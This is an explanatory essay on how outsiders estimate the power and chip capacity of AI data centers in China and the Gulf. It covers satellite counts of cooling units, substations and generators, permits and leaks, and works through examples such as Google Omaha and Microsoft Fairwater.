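# Estimating the Capacity of AI Data Centers in Countries That Do Not Cooperate

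## What has to be estimated, and what cooperation would supply

An AI data center is a building or cluster of buildings full of AI chips, which are processors specialized for training or running AI models, such as Nvidia's H100 or Huawei's Ascend 910C. Epoch AI, a research group that keeps an open database of these sites, counts buildings as one data center if they are close together (as a rule of thumb, less than 10 km apart), share a hardware owner or an operator, and run hardware made for AI. The largest one it lists, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, has 1,246 megawatts (MW) of power for its computers, enough for a city the size of San Diego.

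Suppose a large building of this sort stands in Inner Mongolia, in northern China, or outside Abu Dhabi, and neither the operator nor the government discloses how many chips it holds. Someone abroad who wants that number has to estimate it from satellite photographs, figures on who makes and buys chips, official notices and newspapers.

Much of the interest in these estimates comes from export controls. The United States restricts sales of advanced chips to China, and estimating what Chinese data centers hold is one way to tell whether the restrictions work. Bloomberg found plans for sites, mostly in Xinjiang and Qinghai, that would run on chips US rules bar from China, as Tom's Hardware reported in *China plans 39 AI data centers with 115,000 restricted Nvidia Hopper GPUs*. Other estimators want to compare countries. In *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*,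 Cottier and Bye (2026) estimate that one of China's largest AI sites has about 7% of the computing capacity of Colossus 2. Governments might also one day agree to limit AI computing, and would then need a way to check each other's compliance. The Federation of American Scientists, in *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*, proposes satellite photographs as one layer of such checks and notes that the International Atomic Energy Agency already has a team of image analysts for nuclear safeguards.

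Few organizations do this work in public. Epoch AI opened its database in November 2025 with 13 sites, all in the United States (*Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub*, 2025). The database now covers 99 sites, still mostly American, and Epoch AI estimates that they hold 46% of the world's deployed AI computing capacity, with a 90% interval of 30% to 79%. (A 90% interval is the range that an estimator gives a 90% chance of containing the true value.) Someone who had worked on this database wrote the Federation's study, so agreement between the two is weaker confirmation than it looks. SemiAnalysis, a commercial research firm, sells its model to companies. Its report *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom* (Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi, 2026) counts more than 1,000 data centers of all kinds in China, with over 24 gigawatts (GW) of capacity, and notes that published estimates of the Chinese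 total differ by a factor of 15. Intelligence agencies presumably have their own estimates, though ChinaTalk, in *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, could only hope that the US government secretly keeps a credible one.

### The quantities

**IT power** is the electrical power available to the computing equipment alone, in megawatts. **Facility power** adds what the site needs for cooling, lighting and electrical losses. The ratio between the two capacities is the **peak PUE** (power usage effectiveness):

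facility power = IT power × peak PUE

Epoch AI's *Methodology* assumes a peak PUE of 1.2 for hyperscalers, the giant cloud companies such as Google and Amazon, and 1.4 for everyone else, unless the evidence suggests otherwise. A site with 100 MW of IT power therefore needs 120 or 140 MW in total. A press release about "a 100 MW data center" can mean either IT power or total power, and confusing the two causes an error of 20% to 50%. The PUE that companies advertise is the energy a site used over a year or some other period, divided by the energy its computers used. It is usually lower than the peak PUE because designers size the cooling for the hottest days. Google averaged 1.09 in 2025. Dividing a peak of 120 MW by that average gives 110 MW of IT power, when the right answer might be 100 MW.

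**Cooling capacity** is the most heat, in megawatts, that the site's cooling equipment can remove. Computers turn nearly all their electricity into heat, and power supplies and lights add some more, so cooling capacity is between IT power and facility power. It is useful to outsiders because most cooling equipment is on the roof or beside the building, where a satellite can photograph it.

Megawatts still leave open how much computing a site can do. Chips differ too much for a bare **chip count** to settle that, so estimators convert to **H100-equivalents (H100e)**: the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would match a set of chips in peak 8-bit operations per second. An H100 performs 1.979 × 10¹⁵ of these, and so

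H100e = chip count × operations per second of one chip ÷ (1.979 × 10¹⁵)

By this measure, a Huawei Ascend 910C is equivalent to about 0.76 H100s and an Nvidia B200 to about 2.5. A hall with 100,000 910Cs has about 76,000 H100e, and one with 100,000 B200s has about 250,000. These figures come from data sheets and are upper limits. They leave out memory, the links between chips and the quality of the software, all of which affect actual performance.

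A site with more power can have less computing capacity. Amazon's campus at New Carlisle, Indiana, has more IT power than the Stargate campus that OpenAI uses in Abilene, Texas (1,037 MW against 824 MW), but fewer H100e (818,000 against 1,019,000), because the two sites use different chips.

All of these are capacities, and **actual use** runs below them. Epoch AI puts the average consumption of the sites it covers at 60% to 80% of capacity, because of idle time and maintenance. The **occupancy rate**, the share of a data center's racks that hold equipment, can also be low in a country that has overbuilt. For Huawei's campus at Horinger in Inner Mongolia, Cottier and Bye estimate that the cooling equipment on four buildings can support 286 MW, while Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* puts current IT power at 170 MW. Both figures are reasonable to quote.

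### From a place on the map to a number of chips

An outsider works through six steps, more or less in this order.

1. *Find the site.* The lead normally comes from news, company announcements, commercial directories or social media. If it names only a county or a city, Epoch AI's staff look through satellite images of the area for freshly cleared land and buildings of a familiar shape. The Federation's study is doubtful about finding data centers from images alone, since the halls look like many other big buildings.
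2. *Judge whether it is an AI site.* Cooling units, rows of backup generators and an electrical substation together distinguish a data center from a warehouse. The density of the cooling then separates AI from ordinary computing, because modern AI servers tend to draw more than ten times as much power for their space as the industry average.
3. *Estimate the power.* An analyst identifies the cooling equipment, counts it, and converts the count into cooling capacity and then IT power.
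4. *Infer the chip type.* Without a disclosure, the analyst asks who owns the chips and what that company was buying about three or four months before the building opened.
5. *Compute the chip count.* This is IT power divided by the power that each chip needs, including its share of the server and of the other equipment in the hall.
6. *Judge whether the site is running.* Vapor over cooling towers, fans in motion and cars outside all help. The answer also feeds back into step 4, since a wrong opening date can put the wrong generation of chip in the building.

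Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz argued in late 2024 that satellite images are of limited use for this purpose, because chip quantity, chip type and power consumption are hard to extract from them. The Federation's study concedes that no overhead photograph shows a chip, but defends images as evidence of construction and rough capacity. Much of the disagreement is about how far down the list images can be expected to help. They provide much of the evidence for steps 2 and 3, but little for step 4 except a date.

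The later steps multiply and divide the results of the earlier ones, so errors multiply too. Epoch AI says that 80% of its IT power estimates fall within a factor of 1.4 of the truth. Suppose the power per chip and the occupancy rate are each uncertain by the same factor. If all three errors push the chip count in the same direction, it is off by 1.4 × 1.4 × 1.4, or about 2.7. If the errors are independent, they partly cancel, and the combined factor is about 1.8. Published ranges are similarly wide. Cottier and Bye, for example, put Horinger at 81,000 H100e, with a 90% interval of 36,000 to 141,000.

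Epoch AI's figures work out to about 1,180 H100e per megawatt at Colossus 2 and about 480 at Horinger. Mistaking one site's type of chip for the other's would therefore make a capacity estimate wrong by a factor of about 2.5, even if the power estimate were exactly right. Any site that analysts fail to find is missing from the national total.

### What a cooperative setting supplies

When a company states how many chips of which type it has installed, steps 4 and 5 are unnecessary, and analysts can estimate power from the chips to check step 3. Epoch AI considers this more reliable than estimating power from cooling equipment, but seldom has the data to do it.

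In the United States, public records contain much of the information needed to estimate a data center's capacity, even when the company discloses nothing. Backup generators burn diesel, so a data center normally needs an air-quality permit, and the permit documents list the number of generators and the capacity of each. Their total capacity often approximates the site's peak power, though at the largest AI sites it increasingly falls well short. Permit applications may also include blueprints, the number of planned buildings, the address and the owner. Tax agreements with local governments and statements from utilities provide further information. In May 2025, for example, Memphis's public utility stated that xAI's first Colossus site was receiving 150 MW and had asked for another 150. For Abilene, Epoch AI has six sources on power, including direct reports and its own cooling and chip models.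 The estimates range from 139 to 190 MW of facility power per building, and Epoch AI settled on 147.

Public information about American data centers is incomplete. Local governments differ in what they publish, plans change after permits are issued, and the contracts under which AI companies rent capacity from cloud companies are often secret. A permit also does not guarantee compliance. Aerial photographs in April 2025 showed 35 gas turbines at the Memphis site, where xAI had permits for 15.

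Non-cooperation is a matter of degree, and the missing information differs between the Gulf and China. In the United Arab Emirates, companies publicize their projects but provide little documentation. Khazna, an Emirati data center builder, published the floor area, number of halls and capacity of its site at Ajman. It also said in April 2025 that the steel structures were complete, although a photograph from earlier that month showed unfinished foundations. (The Federation's study acknowledges that Khazna may have meant something else by "steel structures".) The opening, first planned for the third quarter of 2025, slipped to December 2026. The much larger Stargate site near Abu Dhabi is projected to have 1,000 MW of IT power in early 2028. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate UAE* lists the Emirati company G42 only as the "likely" owner of the site's chips. Data Center Map's *Stargate UAE* page,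 part of a public directory, withholds the exact location, citing the geopolitical situation.

China publishes more than a newcomer might expect, almost all of it in Chinese, but the tenant is often missing. A local government announced in September 2026 that one of the Horinger buildings had completed its acceptance filing, and an occupancy rate has been reported for the surrounding district. ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, occupies roughly a fifth of China's delivered data center capacity by SemiAnalysis's count, but it rents nearly all of it and, as a private company, files no annual report with the US securities regulator. Epoch AI's *VNET Bayin Ulanqab*, on another Inner Mongolian site, therefore gives 221 MW of IT power but lists ByteDance as both chip owner and user only as "speculative". Leaks sometimes fill the gap. TechNode (2026) relayed a Bloomberg report, from unnamed people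 familiar with the matter, that the AI developer DeepSeek plans to install at least 160,000 Huawei chips at a site in the same region. The leak gives a chip type and number that no photograph would have shown, but the plan depends on how many chips Huawei can make.

None of these operators appears to be hiding the building itself. A government that intended to break a promise to stay under a limit would have reason to go further, and would probably start by disguising the site.

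### Images: what they show, cost and leave out

Most of the images used in this work are **optical imagery** (also called electro-optical), which records reflected sunlight. **Resolution** is the width of ground that one pixel covers. At 30 cm an analyst can make out single fans on a cooling unit, while at 10 m only buildings and cleared land are visible. The European Sentinel-2 satellites provide free 10 m images often, which makes them useful for dating construction. Google Earth has sharper free images, but they are usually old. Commercial suppliers such as Airbus, Vantor and Planet Labs charge from about $15 to several hundred dollars per square kilometer, so a recent high-resolution image costs hundreds to several thousand dollars. Cloud and smoke block optical imagery. **Thermal imagery** records the infrared radiation that surfaces emit. Analysts infer temperature from it, which can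 help show whether a site is running. Its resolution is far coarser than that of optical imagery. HotSat-2, which the British company SatVu launched on 30 March 2026, has a resolution of up to 3.5 m.

The supplier's own government can also restrict imagery. After the United States and Israel attacked Iran in February 2026, Washington asked all satellite imagery providers to withhold pictures of the conflict region indefinitely, according to a Planet Labs email to customers reported by Al-Monitor (2026). Vantor's one-off releases from the Gulf had stopped in March, according to the Columbia Journalism Review. Planet Labs lifted its restrictions around the start of July (SatNews, *Breaking Orbital Silence*, 2026), but Abdel-Ghani (2026), in *US blocks satellite imagery to conceal the impact of its strikes*, relayed a *New York Times* account of new pressure from the Trump administration in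 November. On 2 December, the Israeli news site NEWSru.co.il reported in *Коммерческие спутниковые компании ограничивают съемку Ближнего Востока* (2026) that commercial companies were restricting images of the Middle East.

Sentinel-2 stayed available during the spring blackout. *The Gulf states did not buy imagery independence* (Kelevitch, 2026) describes how the *Washington Post* used it to check pictures of damaged US bases that Iranian state media had published. It is a poor substitute for high-resolution imagery of a data center, because at 10 m a roof full of chillers looks much like a bare roof. Epoch AI's only high-resolution picture of the Stargate site near Abu Dhabi dates from 16 November 2025, before the war. Epoch estimated that the site's first two buildings would open around 1 December 2026 by comparing them with the Ajman building. In the November picture they looked three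 to six months behind it, but they had been going up faster.

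## Counting cooling equipment in satellite photographs

Nearly all the electricity that computers use becomes heat, so a building whose computers draw 100 MW has to remove about 100 MW of heat for as long as they run. Data Center Frontier's *Tech Explainer*, an introduction from a trade publication, divides cooling into capturing heat from the computers, carrying it out of the room, and releasing it outdoors. Only the equipment that releases the heat is visible in satellite photographs, but the amount needed grows with the power the computers draw.

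Older data halls blow cold air through the servers, while newer AI halls use liquid to carry heat away from the chips. ASHRAE's *Integrated Design Principles*, guidance from the American society of heating and cooling engineers, describes liquid cooling as the industry standard for AI. Either way, the heat has to leave the building. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) argues for tracking chips instead of data centers, but says cooling equipment might still distinguish AI sites from other data centers, whether they use air or liquid cooling.

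Floor area is an alternative to cooling equipment and is easier to measure. *Assessing the Carbon Emissions and Energy Consumption of U.S. Hyperscale Data Centers* (2026) found a high correlation between floor area and power capacity, and used area, climate and other features to estimate capacities missing from its data. This works for a large number of similar buildings. AI sites are less uniform because the power of a server rack has risen several-fold in a few years. Two halls of the same size can differ just as much in megawatts, and their cooling equipment would differ too.

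Long before AI data centers existed, nuclear analysts used cooling equipment this way to study a plutonium reactor at Khushab that Pakistan denied having for years. The Institute for Science and International Security's *Analysis of IKONOS Imagery of the Plutonium Production Reactor at Khushab* inferred from the size of the cooling towers that they could remove 50 to 100 MW of heat. The reactor's capacity was believed to be about 50 MW. The images showed no sign that the site generated electricity, so nearly all the heat had to leave through the cooling system, as it does at a data center. *Combining Satellite Imagery* (2012) later used three-dimensional measurements to check whether the towers' horizontal area reliably indicated each reactor's heat output, and therefore the most plutonium it could produce.

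Cooling equipment also puts an upper limit on a data center's capacity. Operators often install more cooling than their computers need, but they cannot keep running more computers than the equipment can cool.

### Telling the types apart

The conversion to megawatts depends on the type of equipment, so an analyst has to settle that before counting anything.

An air-cooled chiller is a refrigeration machine in a long box. Refrigerant absorbs heat from the building, a compressor squeezes the refrigerant until it is hotter than the outside air, and rows of small fans blow that air past the hot coils. At the Stargate campus in Abilene, Epoch AI found rows of these boxes with 24 fans each. A cooling tower sprays warm water over porous material while a much larger fan pulls air through it, and the water cools mainly because some of it evaporates. Towers usually serve water-cooled chillers, which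 are normally indoors, so the analyst counts the towers instead.

According to the Federation of American Scientists, cooling towers appear as square or rectangular clusters with large round fan openings, while air-cooled chillers look like shipping containers with a grid of small fans. The Colossus site in Memphis has both, so each type needs its own count and formula. A tower fan 5.5 m wide spans about 18 pixels in a 30 cm image, but a chiller fan about a meter wide spans only three. The Federation's study finds that chiller fans are generally distinct only in images sharper than 30 cm.

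Power plants provide a test of how well people recognize cooling equipment in satellite images. In *A Methodology to Estimate Water Demand for Thermal Power Plants*, a technical note from the World Resources Institute, Luo, Krishnaswami and Li (2018) set out to estimate plants' water use in countries that do not publish the figures. They identified each plant's cooling technology and fuel by eye in free satellite images, then applied standard factors for water use. In a test on 200 American plants, the precision was 90% for cooling technology, 89% for fuel and 69% for water demand. Lohrmann, Farfan and colleagues (2019), in *Global scenarios for significant water use reduction in thermal power plants*, also used satellite imagery in estimating the water demand of 13,863 generating units around the world.

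Power plants are easier to study than data centers in one respect, since some of their cooling towers are as big as buildings. I would therefore be wary of applying the 90% figure to data centers. The drop from 90% to 69% probably does apply, because an analyst who identifies the right type can still get the conversion wrong.

### From fans to megawatts

For its model, Epoch AI collected the specifications of hundreds of cooling products from catalogs. It then used regression to fit formulas that predict a unit's cooling capacity from the number of fans, their diameter and the unit's floor area, all of which are visible in a photograph. The formula for air-cooled chillers uses the number of fans, because each extra fan pushes more air over more coil. Cooling towers have a separate formula. A tower's capacity depends on how much fill material it contains and how much air passes through it,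 and both increase with the tower's size.

The analyst multiplies the capacity of one unit by the number of units and divides by the cooling overhead to get IT power:

IT power = capacity per cooling unit × number of cooling units ÷ cooling overhead

The **cooling overhead** is a number slightly above 1 that accounts for the heat from power supplies and lights. We can estimate it from the rule of thumb in SemiAnalysis' *Datacenter Anatomy Part 2* that the cooling system uses 60% to 80% of the electricity that does not go to the computers, while electrical losses, lighting and offices account for the rest. For example, a site with 100 MW of IT power and a peak PUE of 1.4 draws another 40 MW, of which the cooling system uses 24 to 32 MW. The other 8 to 16 MW turns into heat in the building, so the equipment has to remove 108 to 116 MW, and the cooling overhead is between 1.08 and 1.16.

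Multiplying IT power by the peak PUE then gives facility power. Epoch AI bases its defaults (1.2 for hyperscalers, 1.4 for others) on several published figures, including an industry average PUE of 1.44 for sites of 30 MW or more. An analyst who does not know who runs a site may choose the wrong default, which changes the estimate of facility power by about 17% but does not affect the estimate of IT power. New buildings may fit neither default. According to ASHRAE, integrated liquid-cooled sites can reach a PUE near 1.10, compared with 1.4 to 1.6 for traditional designs.

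A photograph does not show the **operating point** of cooling equipment, meaning the temperatures and fan speeds at which it runs. A chiller removes more heat on a cool day than on a hot one, and more if the water it supplies does not have to be very cold. The chiller maker Johnson Controls says that warmer chilled water lets one of its designs do the same job with 27% fewer chillers, according to MSP Channel's *Johnson Controls releases second data centre reference*. Each remaining chiller then removes about 37% more heat but looks the same from above. Epoch AI says that the operating point could make actual capacity up to twice or half what its model predicts, though it has not seen errors that large in practice.

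The photograph also doesn't show which units are spares, and the formula for IT power has no term for them. Trane's *1 GW AI Factory Reference Design*, a manufacturer's guide, recommends running the spare chillers along with the others, each at a reduced load. One of its charts marks a design maximum of 850 tons of cooling per unit (about 3 MW) and a reduced level of 730 tons. All the fans would be turning, and an analyst who counted each chiller at its maximum would overstate the load by 16%.

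Research on cities offers an independent check on this kind of regression. *Estimating cooling capacities from aerial images using convolutional neural networks* (2023), cited in Epoch AI's *Methodology*, describes software that Florian Barth and three colleagues trained to find chillers and cooling towers in aerial photographs. They estimated capacity from the number of chiller fans and the diameter of tower fans. In an industrial area of Freiburg, Germany, with an estimated 205 MW of cooling, the software found 88% of the capacity, and 88% of its detections were correct. In the city center, 77% of its detections were correct.

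Those figures are about finding the equipment. For the megawatts, the better test is in Barth, Menberg and colleagues (2025), *Quantifying the cooling demand of Manhattan using aerial images*. The team fitted one line to 527 models of air-cooled chillers and got 53.3 kW of cooling per fan. Another line, for 634 cooling towers with fans on top, gave 130.5 kW per square meter of floor area. Then they compared the results with equipment of known capacity:

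| | Air-cooled chillers, Karlsruhe campus | Cooling towers, Manhattan |
|---|---|---|
| Units tested | 36 | 596 |
| True total capacity | 14.9 MW | 2.3 GW |
| Estimated total | 16.0 MW | 2.8 GW |
| Error in the total | 7.7% too high | 23% too high |
| Average deviation per unit, relative to average capacity | 18.5% | 48% |

The software's total errors in counting fans and measuring areas were under 1%, so the error came from converting those measurements to cooling capacity. The capacity estimates were generally too high for towers above 16 MW, which is a problem for studying data centers, where large units are common.

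Adding up estimates for many cooling units reduces the error more for a city than for a single site. Barth and colleagues put the uncertainty in cooling capacity at 51% for a single Manhattan building and about 2% for the whole island, because an overestimate on one roof offsets an underestimate on another. A data center may have dozens of copies of the same chiller, so if the formula is 20% too high for one, it is 20% too high for all of them and the errors don't cancel.

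The formula for city chillers would also give poor estimates for the largest new ones. Johnson Controls sells a data center chiller that removes up to 3.5 MW of heat. At the formula's 53.3 kW per fan, it would need 66 fans, but the largest unit in the Karlsruhe team's training images had 32. Analysts have to fit a regression for AI sites to the equipment those sites buy, and refit it when the products change.

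### The Omaha example

Epoch AI demonstrates the model on Google's data center in Omaha, Nebraska. The image shows a building with seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 m in diameter. Epoch AI uses these to calculate a cooling capacity of 210.5 MW, which it compares with a state permit document that lists a water flow of 144,480 gallons per minute.

Converting the flow into heat takes an engineering convention: 3 gallons per minute make one "cooling tower ton", and one such ton is 4,396 watts. So

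144,480 ÷ 3 × 4,396 W ≈ 212 MW

which is within 1% of the model's answer.

However, the permit's figure is for two buildings. NDEE's *Fact Sheet for OP25S2-008* (2025), a draft from Nebraska's environmental regulator, lists 14 cooling towers in Buildings 1 and 2. Each tower has two cells, or fan compartments, and each cell has a flow of 5,160 gallons per minute, so the 28 cells total 144,480. The seven towers of one building therefore account for half the flow, 72,240 gallons per minute, or about 106 MW.

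The 210.5 MW is much more likely to be for both buildings, with a loosely worded caption, than to show that the model was too high by a factor of two at one of the few sites where anyone can check it. Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* (2026) gives each building 79 MW of IT power, far too little to need 210 MW of cooling. The Karlsruhe formula for cooling towers also supports this reading. A 15 MW tower would cover about 116 square meters, which leaves a square 7.6 m wide for each 5.5 m fan, while a 30 MW tower would need squares almost 11 m wide.

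Even the 106 MW is uncertain, because the heat a tower removes depends on how much the water cools as well as how fast it flows. The convention assumes that the water leaves the tower 10 °F (5.6 °C) cooler than it came in. If the difference were 15 °F, the same flow would carry 50% more heat. The 4,396 watts also include heat added by the chillers' compressors. Barth and colleagues, who wanted the cooling capacity of the chillers, matched the same 3 gallons per minute to only 3.51 kW. By that conversion, one Omaha building has about 85 MW of cooling, if it uses chillers at all. The difference between the two conversions may explain why 106 MW is 1.34 times the building's IT power, which is too much for a site with a peak PUE of 1.2. The 85 MW figure is 1.07 times the IT power, about what the cooling overhead would suggest.

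The date of the photograph matters as well. In July 2024, Epoch AI saw three cooling towers at Building 2. Anyone who had taken that for the finished set would have credited the building with about 45 MW of cooling instead of 106. At Building 3 the towers were spaced so unusually in May 2026 that it was hard to be sure the set was complete. In Nebraska there is paperwork to consult. A July 2026 notice, the Nebraska Department of Water, Energy, and Environment's *Westwood Solutions LLC*, proposed to allow 24 more towers at the site, with two cells each. (Westwood Solutions is the name on the permits.)

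### Fairwater: dry coils taken for cooling towers

The model's best-known mistake was its estimate for Microsoft's Fairwater data center in Mount Pleasant, Wisconsin. Epoch AI applied the formula for cooling towers to the site's cooling equipment and got 1.5 GW, which is unrealistic for a building of that size. It later learned that the units were air-cooled condensers, which keep the fluid in closed coils and blow dry air across them, so nothing evaporates. Epoch AI's *Microsoft Fairwater Wisconsin* (2026) now gives the building's IT power as 369 MW, about a quarter of the mistaken figure.

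It is easy to see how this happened. PPC Land's *Microsoft builds world's most powerful AI datacenter in Wisconsin*, which draws on the company's documentation, reports that the site has 172 fans, each 20 feet (6.1 m) across. These are larger than the fans on Google's cooling towers in Omaha. Lockwood's technical notes on Fairwater describe the cooling plant as a large separate building with two "fins". Microsoft's own description of it as the second largest *water-cooled* chiller plant on the planet would not have helped much, because water-cooled chillers normally come with cooling towers.

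Scaling up from Omaha roughly reproduces the model's wrong answer of 1.5 GW for Fairwater. If the Omaha figure of 210.5 MW is for both buildings, it works out to about 7.5 MW for each of the 28 fans. A 6.1 m fan sweeps 23% more area than a 5.5 m one, so scaling by area gives 9.2 MW per fan, or 1.6 GW for Fairwater's 172 fans. If the Omaha figure were for one building, the same arithmetic would put Fairwater above 3 GW, which is another reason to think that the caption is just loosely worded. Fairwater's actual 369 MW is about 2.1 MW of computers per fan.

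A fan on a cooling tower can move several times as much heat as an identical fan blowing across dry coils, because water evaporates into the tower's air. Warming a kilogram of air by 10 °C takes about 10 kilojoules. If the same air also picks up 10 grams of water vapor, it carries off about 24 kilojoules more.

Epoch AI noticed the error because 1.5 GW was absurd for one building. A similar mistake on a smaller building would be much harder to notice. At a site with 90 MW of IT power, it would give an estimate of about 370 MW, which is plausible because Fairwater's first building really has that much. In the United States, Epoch AI sometimes identifies the exact type of cooling from drone video and thermal images, but foreign analysts can't count on flying a drone over a data center in Inner Mongolia.

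A row of very large fans may also become weaker evidence of evaporative cooling as more operators choose dry equipment. ASHRAE reports that warm-water cooling without chillers allows near-zero water use in many climates, and manufacturers advertise designs for gigawatt sites that need no cooling towers.

### Buildings with nothing to count

Amazon Web Services has a standard data center building with no obvious cooling fans outside. According to Epoch AI, such a building can still house tens of thousands of Trainium chips, Amazon's own AI processors. Epoch AI's cooling model does not cover this design, which is a sizable gap in the method because Amazon is one of the largest buyers of AI computing in the world.

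A building can get rid of heat without rooftop machinery if it moves enough outside air. The Uptime Institute, an advisory firm for data center operators, describes large walls of fans that can release heat directly outdoors. It says that cooling from the edges of a room works for racks of up to about 20 to 25 kW and struggles above that. The Nvidia racks at Fairwater are each rated for 140 kW, according to Lockwood. That gap would explain why Epoch AI expects Amazon's design to become less viable as power densities rise.

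Low-power racks are less viable, but an operator could still use them. 100 MW of computers would need 5,000 racks at 20 kW each, compared with about 700 at 140 kW. The hall would be much larger and the cables between chips longer, but an operator with plenty of land might accept that.

Other cooling equipment is missing from the photographs for ordinary reasons. Barth and colleagues list units under roofs or other structures, units with less visible types of fans, and systems that discharge heat into a lake, as in Geneva. They therefore treat their city totals as minimums. Likewise, the cooling equipment in a photograph of a data center sets an upper limit on how much computing the building can support only if the photograph shows all of the equipment.

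## Substations, generators and construction progress

Every megawatt that leaves a data center as heat first arrives as electricity. The equipment that supplies it therefore sets a second limit on the site's capacity, separate from the cooling:

facility power ≤ grid supply + on-site generation

Backup generators are most useful as evidence for buildings whose cooling is out of sight, such as Amazon's standard data center, which still needs backup power. The Federation of American Scientists reproduces an image of Amazon's campus in Madison County, Mississippi, in which Epoch AI has outlined the backup generators.

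### Reading the equipment from above

Power lines reach a large site at a voltage much too high for servers, so a substation lowers it with transformers, which look like large boxes from above. Around them, usually on an open gray lot, are thin steel frames (gantries) that hold up the wires, and metal bars (busbars) that carry the current. A switchyard looks similar but normally has no transformers, because it only routes power from one line to another. An analyst needs images with a resolution of 50 cm or finer to see these features.

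From above, backup generators look like thin pale rectangles in evenly spaced rows beside the building. Unlike chillers, they have no visible fans. Gas turbines, which can supply a site's main power, are larger. Their exhaust stacks look like circles, and each turbine has a square air filter nearby.

The analyst next works out how many megawatts the equipment can supply. For generators and turbines, this means identifying the model, looking up the output of one unit and multiplying by the count. In *Bypassing the Grid*, Thomas surveys 59 American data centers that plan to generate their own power. Among them, the Stargate campus in Abilene has ten turbines that supply 360 MW, or 36 MW each. Meta's site in El Paso will have 813 small gas generators of 450 kW each, which makes 366 MW. At a site in New Albany, Ohio, the first phase calls for 32 gas engines totaling 126 MW. Satellite images from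 May 2026 showed 18 of the engines, or about 71 MW.

Identifying a generator's model is harder than counting generators. Oracle's campuses in Texas will use 620 gas engines, which Thomas describes as 3 to 5 MW each. An analyst who counted every engine correctly but knew only that range could estimate the total at anywhere from 1.9 to 3.1 GW. Oracle's contract is for 2.3 GW. A unit's shape can also mislead, because Boom Supersonic is selling a 42 MW turbine in a package the size of a shipping container, and a diesel generator of a few megawatts also looks like a container.

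Transformer capacity is even harder to estimate, because it rises steeply with size. In a textbook transformer, the voltage is proportional to the cross-section of the iron core and the current to the cross-section of the copper windings. If the proportions stay the same, both areas grow with the square of the transformer's length, so its capacity, which is voltage times current, grows with the fourth power. A transformer 8 m long is about 27 pixels long in a 30 cm image. An analyst who measures it two pixels too long overestimates its length by 7.5% and its capacity by a third. In a 50 cm image, the same two pixels lead to a 60% overestimate of capacity. Real designs don't follow the rule exactly, which adds to the uncertainty.

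A substation's total area is a poor measure of its capacity because the spacing between conductors depends mostly on the voltage. Analysts get better results by comparing the substation with a nearby one whose capacity they know.

### The Colossus site in Memphis

In July 2024 the local utility, Memphis Light, Gas and Water, published a Google Earth picture of xAI's Colossus site that marked an existing 8 MW substation northeast of the data center and a future 150 MW substation to the northwest. Later satellite images showed a third substation to the southeast, roughly as large as the northwestern one, and the Federation's study inferred that it could also supply about 150 MW.

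The utility's figures from May 2025 support this. xAI was then receiving 150 MW, with 8 MW coming from the old substation and 142 MW from the new one. The utility was building another substation for the further 150 MW that xAI had requested. Cleanview, the company Thomas runs, judges from satellite images that this substation is now complete, which would bring the grid supply to 300 MW.

This was an easy test. The study used an image from October 2025, five months after the utility published the request for another 150 MW, so the answer was already public. The two substations were also on the same site, and the same utility used both to supply the same customer. An analyst looking at a substation in Inner Mongolia has no similar substation like this to compare it with.

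The Federation's study calls the method "only marginally accurate" because the northwestern substation supplies 142 MW and the southeastern one 150 MW. That judgment seems too harsh. The old substation supplies another 8 MW, which together with the 142 MW makes 150 MW, so the utility probably divided a 150 MW allotment between the old and northwestern substations. In that case, 142 MW would be the amount agreed with xAI, and the northwestern substation's equipment may well be able to carry 150 MW.

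The substations supplied only part of the power, because xAI had also brought in 35 gas turbines, 20 more than its permits covered. Aerial photographs from a flight for an environmental law group revealed them. After residents complained, xAI began to remove the extra turbines. It received approval for 15 permanent turbines by July 2025, and a satellite image from October showed 12. Converting the count to megawatts would have required knowing the model of every turbine, but Cleanview names a model (the Solar SMT-130) only for the 15 in the original permit.

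A site with its own generators can use more power than its substations deliver. Epoch AI's *Colossus 1* puts the site's IT power alone at 340 MW, above the 300 MW it gets from the grid. The generators can also be off site. Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* reports that xAI put the turbines for Colossus 2 across the state line in Mississippi, possibly to get approval sooner. Cables bring the power to the buildings, so a photograph of the data center alone would not show the power plant.

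### Why a correct reading can still mislead

An analyst who knows the rating of every transformer still has to allow for spares. Operators who need uninterrupted power normally install at least one more transformer than the load requires. If a substation has three 100 MW transformers and has to keep working when one fails, it can reliably supply 200 MW, although the ratings add up to 300 MW. With two equal transformers, one of them a spare, the sum is twice the usable capacity. The same applies to turbines at a site that generates its own power.

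Backup generators, by contrast, tend to lead to underestimates, because at the largest AI sites their total rating can be far below peak power. A plausible reason is that operators can pause model training during an outage and would then need backup only for whatever can't stop. Generators are therefore better evidence of a site's minimum size than of its total.

A substation beside a data center may also serve other customers. At Khazna's Ajman site, an Etihad Water and Electricity Company power station already stood to the northwest five months before Khazna announced the project. Someone who first saw the site after construction could easily have assumed that the whole station served the data center.

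A further problem is that the station is inside a white-roofed building. In a hot, dry country such as the UAE, operators may put substations indoors to control the temperature. Chinese substations are often in rectangular buildings too, according to Epoch AI, although they are still identifiable from the cables coming out. Some of these buildings contain gas-insulated switchgear, which uses a gas that insulates better than air so that the conductors can be much closer together. An analyst then can't count the transformers or compare the substation's area with that of an open-air one in Tennessee. At many Chinese and Gulf sites, an analyst can see from the photograph that there is a grid connection but can learn little about its size.

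### Dating a site from its construction

Images are better at showing when a site will open. Construction changes large areas of ground, so coarse images are often good enough. Old images are also easier to get than new ones. The visible work follows a regular order, in which crews clear the land, lay foundations, put up a steel frame, add the roof and then the walls, and install cooling equipment and substations. Engineers then test the systems, a stage called commissioning. An image from the foundation stage can also show the layout of the floor, which no later image will show. The layout may indicate how many rows of racks the hall will hold.

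Each pixel of a free Sentinel-2 image covers 100 square meters. The Ajman building, at 100,000 square meters, fills about 1,000 pixels, while a chiller the size of a shipping container fills less than a third of one. The images are therefore good for dating land clearing and roof construction but not for showing whether chillers have arrived. According to Epoch AI, new low-resolution images are available roughly every three days in clear weather.

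Epoch AI assumes by default that a building starts operating 150 days after its roof is finished. That leaves time to fit out the interior, install the racks and connect the network. If the cooling or power equipment is still missing after 150 days, Epoch AI postpones its estimate until there is evidence of both.

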